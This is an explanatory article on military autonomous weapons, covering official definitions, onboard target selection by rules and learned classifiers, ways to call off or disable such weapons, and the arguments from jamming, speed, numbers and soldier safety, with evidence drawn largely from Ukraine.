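# Military robots: should autonomous weapons decide on board, and how can they be stopped?

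## What is an autonomous weapon, and how does it choose a target?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. A landmine fits this definition because the weight of a foot or a wheel sets it off and nobody picks the victim. So do the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and a few recent drones that dive into whatever their image-recognition software classifies as a target from camera images. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, but they still disagree about which machines the term covers.

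### Two official definitions

Most discussion starts from one of two definitions. One is in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Selecting a target means identifying an individual object, or a specific group of objects, for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the change matters less than it may seem, since the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

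The other definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also describes these weapons as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. Once activated, the weapon applies force when a reading from its sensor, which may measure heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals, matches a stored "target profile". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* explains this profile as a generalized approximation of a type of target. For the ICRC (2026), the important consequence is that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

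The two definitions cover nearly the same machines. Neither requires artificial intelligence, and both exclude weapons that only steer themselves towards a target a person has already chosen. They differ on mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons but the US Department of Defense excludes from its directive, along with cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles.

Some governments and scholars define autonomy much more narrowly. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object that such a definition appears to serve a political aim, because it lets a government reject autonomous weapons without giving anything up. They find the American and Red Cross wording too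 broad for most purposes, since read literally it covers combat dogs and chatbots that single out people online to persuade. They still keep it as a base, to which lawmakers can add what a given rule needs, such as which functions run without a person and whether the target is a human being or an object. They would also add "if properly functioning" to the base definition. Otherwise, a weapon that has broken down and can no longer select targets as designed would fall outside any rule written for autonomous weapons, just when the rule is most needed. By their account, a UN expert group agreed a definition in 2026 that largely follows the American one but covers only weapons whose attacks result in loss of life.

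The ICRC says that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only ever execute processes, although people who write about these weapons often say that the machine "decides". "Onboard decision-making" is therefore best read narrowly, to mean that a computer inside the weapon, without a link to an operator, works out which object to attack.

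### From remote control to full autonomy

The American categories depend on who selects the target. An operator who steers a wire-guided missile all the way to a tank is controlling it remotely, and the Pentagon's directive does not cover such manually guided munitions.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles until it has a target and then crashes into it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, human operators largely piloted the earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. It could keep pursuing the target even after the data link failed.

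An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Ship defence guns called close-in weapon systems are an example. They fire on incoming missiles without waiting for permission, but the ICRC notes that the user can cancel or suspend the attack. Under the Pentagon's standard, the operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

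The Israeli Harpy drone is the usual example of a weapon that needs no human operator after launch. In the early 1990s it could already detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the American definition.

The US definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes those supervised by an operator, so a ship's gun can be autonomous even if someone can override it. Most critics think the important legal and moral question is whether a person selected the targets, rather than whether someone supervises the weapon.

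That line is not entirely clear, for two reasons. The first is the phrase "specific target group". The Pentagon's examples are a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla of ships, and it explicitly excludes a general class, such as a model of tank. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the directive does not settle whether a person has selected those tanks. The longer the interval between the human choice and the strike, the harder it is to say that a person has.

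The other difficulty comes from the wording, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that its owner *intends* to use only on targets a person has selected. A single machine can meet both definitions. The Altius drones of the US firm Anduril can carry out a whole mission on their own, and the company has marketed them with a supervising operator. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on every attack. The army that owns such a drone could change its category by changing an instruction or a setting, and an outside observer might see no difference.

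It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a weapon chose its own target, as the case of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows. A 2021 UN report described its use in the Libyan civil war against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The lack of a data link fits either account, since a drone can lose its link before or after somebody has picked the target.

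### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the Pentagon, people more often classify weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself, but a person can step in. With the human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody steps in. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

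*Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, applies these terms differently. Its example of a weapon with a human in the loop is a pistol. It classes a self-aiming rifle as having a human on the loop, although the rifle will not fire unless a person has selected the target. Under Just Security's classification, that rifle has a human *in* the loop. The entry places the human out of the loop for Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and the US Navy's Phalanx, a close-in gun of the kind the ICRC describes as human-supervised. It says that a human may control these systems, but that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine".

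The Phalanx disagreement stems from an ambiguity that different terminology would not remove. "On the loop" can mean that a stop control exists, or that a person has a realistic chance of using it in time. A sentry gun with an off switch meets the first definition but may not meet the second.

Terms such as "human in the loop" also have no agreed legal standing. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy and that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons. A promise to keep a human "in the loop" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies the step at which the human acts.

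### The steps of an attack

Armed forces commonly break an attack into six steps, abbreviated F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Lundgren and Wood recommend describing autonomy at each step instead of calling a whole machine autonomous. The table follows the same order in plainer words, with a drone looking for tanks as the example.

| Step | What happens | Can it run on board? |
|---|---|---|
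| Find | The camera picks up a shape at the edge of a wood | Yes |
| Identify | A person or a program sorts the shape into a class, here "tank", and establishes where it is | Yes |
| Track | The drone keeps the tank in view while both move | Yes |
| Select | The tank becomes the object of the attack | Yes, and a weapon that does this without a person is autonomous |
| Strike | The drone dives | Yes |
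| Assess | Someone or something checks whether the attack worked | Yes for a gun or a drone that returns; a munition that has blown itself up needs another sensor nearby |

The category depends on only one row, the choice of target. Under the American definition, a weapon in which software does the other five steps still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator chooses the target. The weapon may find, identify and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide itself to impact.

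How much the remaining human step matters depends on whether a person or the machine found the target. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has found and understood than for a machine to find a target and hand it to a person. In the second case, the operator chooses among candidates the software has suggested, perhaps from a small picture on a screen, and may have no independent reason to think that the shape by the trees is a tank.

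### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

Onboard selection can work in two quite different ways, and much of the present dispute concerns the newer one.

The older way to choose a target is to apply a rule written by an engineer. Weapons that home in on radar, such as the Harpy, work this way. Radars transmit radio signals, which a receiver in the weapon measures. Software compares the signals with a stored description of enemy radars, and if they match, the weapon flies towards the source. Iron Dome applies rules to moving objects. Its radar detects an object in the air, and the system uses features such as direction and speed to work out whether it is worth shooting down. Anyone with access to such a rule can read what kind of thing will trigger the weapon and what the rule doesn't check. A rule for matching radar signals, for example, doesn't check who is standing beside the antenna.

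A tank or a truck sends out no such signal, and engineers have never found a short list of rules that picks out tanks in photographs from every angle, in snow or smoke, or partly hidden by a hedge. So they use a learned system, typically an image classifier. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules.

To create training data, developers collect many pictures, and people label each one, for example as a tank, truck or tractor. The program turns a picture's pixels into numbers, passes them through a long calculation with very many adjustable values, and produces a score for each label. At first the scores are useless. After each batch of pictures, the training procedure compares the scores with the correct labels and shifts the values slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the program usually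 gives high scores to the right labels, even for new pictures, provided that they resemble the training data.

The program outputs a confidence score, often a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" can be taken to mean that the program is right nine times in ten only if someone has checked its scores against the correct answers for similar pictures. The program also scores objects that were not in its training data, and some of those scores may be high.

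The designers set a threshold for the score. If an object scores above it, the software treats the object as a target; otherwise the weapon keeps searching. As an invented example, suppose testers show a classifier 100 pictures of tanks and 100 of tractors. With a threshold of 0.80, it flags 92 tanks and 9 tractors as targets. At 0.95, it flags 70 tanks and 2 tractors. Raising the threshold reduces the number of tractors flagged but misses more tanks, and as long as some tractors score above some tanks, no setting eliminates both errors. When the designers choose a threshold, long before the weapon is used, they are choosing how many wrong strikes to accept for each missed target.

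What sets off the classifier depends on all its adjusted values together, not on a written rule that a lawyer or commander could read. People find out what it does mainly by testing it, so the choice of test pictures matters more than it would for a simple radar-matching rule.

Training normally ends before a weapon is used. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that kept adjusting its own values in the field almost certainly could not go through the testing required before an army may lawfully field it. They therefore reject a definition that Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022, because they think it makes such learning a necessary feature of autonomous weapons. This criticism seems overstated, since in the definition they quote, a weapon only "may also" have some ability to change its own rules.

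Learned software and autonomy are separate properties. A landmine is autonomous but has no computer, while a drone can use a learned classifier to highlight vehicles on an operator's screen and still be only semi-autonomous. The hardest cases combine the two, and some of the technology for them comes from outside the arms industry. *Warfare* notes that self-driving cars use very similar computer vision, trained on different data, so progress in consumer products also advances military ones.

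### The machines

Most autonomous weapons in service are defensive and target objects. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in place, and in almost all cases an operator supervises them in real time. Examples include ship defence guns and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles approaching a vehicle. A sentry gun is less typical because it covers a strip of ground and can fire at anything that moves there, including a person.

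Loitering munitions travel, attack rather than defend, and may search an area their owner has never seen. The ICRC lists them among the trends that could erode the present limits on autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition. Its onboard sensors and software reportedly let it perceive, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. Ukraine has captured weapons to examine, but as the country under attack it also has a reason to stress the danger.

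Armed ground robots are at an earlier stage. CNews' *Китай выпустил человекоподобного робота-солдата. Видео* (2026) reports that China's state arms maker Norinco has a four-legged "robot wolf" with an automatic firearm on its back, meant for precise fire and support. Such a robot could be remote-controlled or autonomous, and the article does not establish which this one is.

In November 2026 the American start-up Foundation Future Industries told the *Financial Times* that it was in direct talks with the Israeli military's chief of staff about supplying up to 1,000 of its Phantom MK1 humanoid robots. They would patrol tunnels in Gaza, detect trip wires and potentially fight. Israel had not confirmed the talks, and its defence ministry declined to comment. Nobody had announced a purchase agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels*.

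A BBC reporter who visited the company's facilities described a Phantom MK1 that ran without an internal battery, had no protection against water or dust and could not get up after a fall, according to Arutz Sheva's *בנו של טראמפ, צה"ל ואלף רובוטים למנהרות חמאס*. The BBC published its investigation in June. Two of the robots went to Ukraine for trials in February 2026. The BBC found that some of the trials were connected with operating weapons, while РБК-Україна's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* describes them as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. The company says that it supports defence uses of its robots in general, provided a human makes the final decision on force, and it does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. An armed Phantom that met this condition would be at most a semi-autonomous weapon.

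Norinco's humanoid robot appeared on Chinese state television on 3 December 2026. It crawled under obstacles, laid a dummy demolition charge and gestured to three robot wolves. A company spokesman said it can also patrol autonomously. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026) cautions that no independent party has verified this and that the filmed demonstration relied on a person in a motion-capture suit. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, found American developers "still a long way off from mass-producing Terminators". The human shape matters little to the question of onboard targeting, because a cheap drone with a camera and a classifier raises the same question.

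### Three ways to stop a weapon, and two disputes

People who talk about "stopping" an autonomous weapon may mean calling off an attack, disabling the weapon or destroying it.

Calling off an attack ends one engagement but leaves the weapon working. For example, a ship's gun ceases fire, or a drone breaks off its dive and goes back to circling. A person's power to halt or redirect an attack in this way is called a human override. An override can stop a single mistake, but it does little about a classifier that mistakes every tractor for a tank, because the weapon can still attack the next tractor.

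Disabling a weapon prevents it from making any attack, at least until someone restores it. A kill switch is a control that disables a weapon, either on command or automatically. The risk of disabling a weapon depends on the machine and when it happens. A disabled sentry gun is harmless, but disabling a ship's gun leaves the crew exposed to the next missile, and a drone that loses power comes down somewhere with its warhead on board.

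Destroying the weapon makes it unrecoverable, so an enemy can't capture it. The owner may build it to self-destruct. Anyone with a suitable weapon can also shoot it down, even when its software doesn't respond to any command.

US Department of Defense policy distinguishes between calling off an attack and disabling the weapon in its reference to the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its operator intended, the policy also calls for it to break off or obtain further input before continuing. A timer or boundary can make a weapon break off even after it loses its radio link, but such limits cover only the situations its designers foresaw.

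Two disputes follow from this. The first is whether autonomous weapons should carry learned software that selects targets on board. The second is whether, and how, people should be able to override, disable or destroy such weapons after launch. The disputes are connected because both involve the weapon's communications link. The owner can use the link to call off an attack, but an enemy can jam it or use it to send a forged command. The Pentagon lists jamming, spoofing and enemy cyber-attack among the causes of weapon failure. Removing the link eliminates this vulnerability, but it also removes the owner's remote kill switch, and the onboard software must then get every selection right because nobody can correct it. If the V2U works as Ukrainian intelligence describes, it can keep attacking where jamming blocks radio control, but a Russian order to break off would not reach it there either.

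## What is gained by putting the decision on board?

Supporters argue that a weapon that selects its own targets keeps working under jamming, reacts faster than a person, lets a small crew use many weapons at once and keeps soldiers out of danger. Some think it could also spare civilians. Most of the figures they offer come from Ukraine, and most of those concern terminal guidance, where a person still chooses the target. Those figures need to be separated from the rest before anyone uses the data to defend weapons that choose for themselves.

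### Jamming

A typical small attack drone in Ukraine sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio until it hits something. A jammer drowns the radio signal in noise, and the pilot loses the picture or the controls, often just before impact. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She describes small Russian jammers that protect 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object, and larger ones that cover wide areas. Pilots also lose the signal behind hills and buildings, and sometimes to their own side's jamming. Even a working link can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck driving at 50 km/h moves roughly 30 to 40 metres.

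Terminal guidance removes the need for the link at the end of the flight. The pilot flies towards the area, finds a truck in the video and marks it with a switch. A small onboard computer then steers the drone, using one program to follow the truck from frame to frame and another to fly the aircraft. Bondar reports that recognition software now works in combat from about a kilometre away, well outside the range of a small jammer.

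According to her best-known figures, this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Nobody measured this in a trial. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, and some of those companies sell the equipment. The report's summary describes the gain as three to four times, but the ranges allow anything from 3.5 times (20 to 70 percent) to eight times (10 to 80 percent). "Hit" is also a loose term, since operators expect the drone to strike within a reasonable radius and not at a tank's weakest point.

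The gain depends heavily on who would otherwise be flying. In the same report, front-line operators put the success rate at 10 to 15 percent for most missions, but at 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. Compared with the skilled pilots, guidance would improve results by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.7. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from making an ordinary soldier as good as an expert, which matters a great deal to an army short of experts but has less to do with jamming.

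Manufacturers claim slightly less. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module called the TFL-1, told UNITED24 Media that its system makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds 10 percent to the cost. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives the company's claim as two to five times, for 10 to 20 percent more. Both estimates come from the seller, but even the least favourable combination, twice the effectiveness for 20 percent more money, would be good value.

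In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that the number of successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry gave no starting number, and it was counting successes rather than reporting a success rate. If an army launched 1,000 guided drones in January and hit 700 targets, then launched 10,000 in September and hit 7,000 (invented figures), its successful strikes would have risen tenfold while its success rate stayed at 70%. The claim is good evidence that Ukraine uses AI guidance far more than it did, but weak evidence of how well the guidance works.

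The ministry published the claim with the results of a test it ran with Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence innovation cluster. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a team needed two hits in up to three attempts. Six of the seven passed and were recommended for procurement. According to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), this was the first test of the technology on such a scale under a single scenario.

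If a system hits with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A system that hits three times in four passes 84 percent of the time, close to the six in seven that passed, so the result fits Bondar's 70 to 80 percent. But seven teams is a very small sample, and if every system hit only 60 percent of the time, six or more would still pass in nearly a quarter of such tests. Neither the ministry nor LB.ua mentions jamming, which is the problem the guidance is supposed to solve, or any other vehicles that the software might have mistaken for the target.

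The interviews and the test are therefore mostly evidence about steering. They don't show that a drone does better when it also chooses what to attack. The ministry maintains that a human decides whether to strike, and according to Bondar, last-mile guidance takes over after the operator has confirmed the target.

Onboard selection adds value where terminal guidance isn't enough, which is against mobile targets in places the pilot's link can't reach. Suppose a valuable launcher sits behind a small jammer. A pilot can see it from outside the jammer's reach, mark it and let the drone complete the attack, so onboard selection would add nothing. But if jamming covers the whole district, nobody can look through the camera when the drone arrives. Someone could still choose a building beforehand from a satellite picture, but a launcher may move after the drone takes off, so the drone has to find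 it on arrival.

Even when radio links are jammed, there are alternatives to onboard selection. Hindustan Times reports that Russia turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't cut off, and to networks in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Both methods keep a person in contact with the weapon, but a cable restricts where a drone can go, and a relay still depends on radio. A fair estimate of what onboard selection adds would compare it with these methods rather than with a pilot who has lost the signal and has no such backup.

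Armies have nonetheless started to use on-board decision-making, or something close to it. In June 2025, Stepanenko (2025) judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither Russia nor Ukraine had reached that point, and Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield. By September 2026, a defence source had told Janes (2026), a publisher of military intelligence, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Janes describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this doesn't show how often a person had picked the target first. The evidence for Russia is more direct, because the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no radio link through which anyone could have picked a target.

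A weapon that works without a link is also still vulnerable to interference. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, Western officials said one theory under discussion in the Latvian military was that jamming had confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. No one has confirmed the theory. If it is right, the drones' autonomy made the outcome worse, because an operator who could see what the drones saw might have noticed that they were in the wrong country.

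### Speed

The American armed forces now treat speed as a possible reason to remove people from the decision. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual that governs how all the services decide what to attack. The Pentagon has not released the manual, which is unclassified, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

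The chapter is a forecast of what may happen and does not authorise any weapon. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying exclusively on AI, and cautions against trusting AI output without human oversight. When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That reply describes present practice, so it does not contradict the chapter's forecast.

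How much time a machine saves depends on the kind of attack, and the clearest case is defence against something fast. Russia's jet-powered attack drones now reach 500 to 600 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, and at that speed a drone covers a kilometre in six or seven seconds. If several arrive together, a person who must find, judge and aim at each one will run out of time, which is why ship defence guns don't wait for a person. The Ukrainian interceptor drone in the same article still has an operator, who picks the incoming drone with one click before the software flies the interceptor to it. Most of the delay was in the flying and aiming, which could be automated while leaving the choice of target to the operator.

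Makers want to automate weapons further. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that an autonomous system can see a target sooner than a human and be more agile. Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC that interceptors with that degree of automation did not exist yet, though some devices had some of it.

The speed argument is weaker for attacks on ground targets, because the approval is often a small part of the delay. In an invented example, a scout drone sees a launcher. Staff spend eight minutes working out what it is and who is nearby, an officer takes thirty seconds to approve the strike, and an armed drone needs four minutes to get there. Removing the officer's approval saves thirty seconds out of twelve and a half minutes, or 4 percent. Removing the staff's check would save eight minutes, but that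 check protects the people living nearby. A commander who says that autonomy makes attacks much faster is probably counting the time saved by removing the check as well as the approval.

Armed forces can speed up targeting without moving the choice into the weapon. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all its forces. In *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026), Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argues that the network could let the forces identify, decide on and engage targets quickly. He thinks its success depends on aligning organisations, technology and trust, which suggests that much of the present delay comes from passing information between people.

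Critics answer that speed is itself a danger. Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". The evidence doesn't support "inevitably", because a defence that shoots down more incoming drones saves civilians. His objection is stronger where operators would have used the extra seconds to check who is near the target.

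The British government has argued about this in public. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and in 2024 it told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. In May 2026 Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". Some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. Carns said his view fitted existing policy, and pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

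His reason, that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop", is about competition more than speed. It holds only if removing the human gives the adversary an advantage. If an enemy's drones waste their warheads on the wrong targets, copying them would be a mistake. The competitive argument therefore depends on the arguments about jamming, speed and numbers, and cannot be counted as an additional one. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that other NATO countries were debating similar changes, and that a senior American special operations officer urged care to ensure that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

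Carns left the post in June, and Andy Burnham's new government has not announced the change that Carns hinted at. In December 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that autonomous weapons could help forces operate in contested areas, but that humans must be involved in weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The government still plans to invest over $6.6 billion in autonomous systems by 2030, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026). Their paper, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, also notes that Britain is the first foreign partner with access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI.

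### Numbers

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, by Bondar's count, and factories can add drones faster than an army can add pilots. A pilot who steers by hand can fly only one drone at a time and has to watch it from launch to impact.

An invented example shows how pilots' time limits a force. Twenty pilots whose flights last thirty minutes can fly forty missions an hour. If 15 percent of the drones hit their targets, they score six hits an hour. Terminal guidance that raised the rate to 75 percent would give thirty. If the drones could also fly themselves to the area, so that a pilot spent only five minutes on each, the twenty pilots could manage 240 missions and 180 hits an hour. The force would then probably run out of drones before it ran out of pilots' time.

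The first improvement in this calculation comes from better steering at the end of the flight and the second from automatic flight, and neither requires the drone to choose its target. Bondar reports that soldiers learn to use autonomous functions in thirty minutes to a day, whereas manual flying took many hours of practice, so guidance also lets more soldiers become operators. She reports that a target which used to need eight or nine drones may now need one or two. The change in hit rates would predict roughly that reduction, so her figure isn't independent evidence for the hit rates.

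The pressure to let software choose targets appears when many drones arrive at once. If an operator needs thirty seconds to judge each picture, 200 drones that reach their targets together would take that person an hour and forty minutes. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, Hindustan Times reports, though nobody has independently verified the claim. An army that wants to attack with so many drones at once has to accept very brief human decisions, hire more people to make them, or let the software choose. Even if the software chose, one person might not be able to supervise so many attacks.

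In an intermediate arrangement, a person chooses a group of targets, such as a particular column of tanks, and the drones divide the targets among themselves. One human decision can then cover many drones, provided the tanks don't scatter before the drones arrive. The American company Shield AI has developed software intended for this arrangement, and *AI-controlled weapons are here and scary* (Dahm, 2026) describes humans specifying the target while the swarm works out how to attack it. In Ukraine, swarms were still being tested in small experiments when Bondar wrote.

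The United States is reorganising its armed forces around large numbers of cheap drones. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under a four-star headquarters. He took the name from the battle of 1415 in which English archers defeated a larger French army, and compared their longbows to cheap drones that can destroy expensive equipment. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November and reported its deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project's leaders planned to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin work.

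The command does not exist yet. The National Law Review explains that the president could create it under existing law if he notifies Congress, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar robotics command with more limited purchasing powers. The project's office can already coordinate investment and recommend where the services should spend. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, citing the *Guardian*, reported that the American budget for 2027 includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

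"Autonomous" has a broad meaning in Project Agincourt. The project's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what they destroy. Remotely piloted drones can do that too. The US Air Force's new uncrewed jets, meant to fly beside crewed fighters, cost about a third as much as an F-35, and the Air Force calls them semi-autonomous. Project Agincourt is good evidence that the Pentagon believes in large numbers of cheap machines, but it isn't evidence of how many of them should choose their own targets.

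### Soldiers at risk

Ukraine's officers and arms makers repeatedly told Bondar that their central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat. Russia has far more people, and Ukraine can't replace its losses. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. Some robots cleared mines and others fired machine guns, and they destroyed the positions.

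However, people controlled the robots at Lyptsi remotely. Distance protected the soldiers, and a remote-controlled machine provides just as much of it as an autonomous one. The same is true of the armed ground vehicles Ukraine uses now. A Ukrainian soldier whom Dahm quotes from a BBC report says they can move by themselves and detect the enemy, but a human still decides whether to open fire because the machines make mistakes.

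Onboard selection makes the operator somewhat safer. A pilot who exchanges radio signals with a drone can give away their position, and the enemy looks for drone crews because they are valuable. A drone without a control link doesn't reveal where its operator is, as Hindustan Times notes, and the crew can launch it and leave. But terminal guidance also shortens the time a pilot spends transmitting, and a fibre-optic cable removes the radio signal. No one seems to have published figures on how many more operators' lives onboard selection saves than these methods do.

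The usual reply is that robots do save soldiers, but they also make governments more willing to attack. A government hesitates before an attack partly because its own soldiers may die, and without that risk it will accept attacks it once thought too dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander would order two raids a month if each put thirty soldiers at risk, and ten if the raids put none at risk. The commander would lose no soldiers, but the people living around the targets would suffer more harm in total unless each raid did a fifth of the former harm or less.

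The strength of this reply depends on the war. Ukraine is fighting off an invasion, and it would be strange to ask it to expose more soldiers so that it becomes more hesitant to fight. The worry applies better to a powerful state deciding whether to begin a raid abroad. It also applies to every remote weapon, and critics raised it against piloted drones long before any drone carried a classifier. Onboard target selection makes the problem worse only to the extent that it removes a remaining constraint, such as the need for trained pilots or for a base within radio range. That is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, not on a measured effect.

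### Restraint

The most ambitious claim for onboard selection is that a machine could follow the laws of war better than a soldier does. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed this argument in the 2000s. He claims that a robot, though imperfect, could do better than frightened and angry people.

Arkin's argument begins with self-preservation. A soldier who sees someone reach into a coat may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait, because its owner loses only a machine if the person turns out to be armed. A robot also has no desire to avenge friends, and it need not dismiss evidence that contradicts its first impression, as people under stress do. Arkin proposed adding a program he called an ethical governor, which would check each intended attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and block any attack that violated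 them.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by a US Army mental health team. Some respondents admitted to mistreating civilians, and those who reported high levels of anger were more likely to have done so. Many said they would not report a comrade who harmed an innocent person. Arkin concluded that soldiers behave worse than people like to believe, and that a machine only has to behave better than they do.

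The survey supports only half of the comparison, because it shows that soldiers break the rules and that anger has something to do with it, but contains no information about machines. The mistreatment it recorded was also largely things like striking civilians or needlessly damaging property. A soldier might do these things in anger at a checkpoint, but a loitering munition would not be used there. The error to fear from such a weapon is misidentifying a tractor as a tank, and the absence of anger does nothing to prevent that.

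Waiting is also harder for some machines than Arkin's argument suggests. A ground robot can hold its position until the situation is clear. A one-way attack drone has limited fuel or battery power and will be lost whether or not it strikes, so its owner has a reason to let it strike a doubtful target. A machine's restraint depends on how its owner programs it, including which targets it looks for. According to the Financial Times, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment.

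David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, now holds a view close to Arkin's. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian harm against military gain. The acceleration of warfare and the arrival of generative AI changed his mind. In 2026 he told the *Guardian*, as Vesti.bg reported, that AI can now weigh the factors a drone operator considers, including whether the target is legitimate and correctly identified and whether civilians would die. He wants engineers to translate the armed forces' existing ethics into a form machines can apply. A person would supervise but not approve each attack. He offered no record of such a weapon making these judgements in combat.

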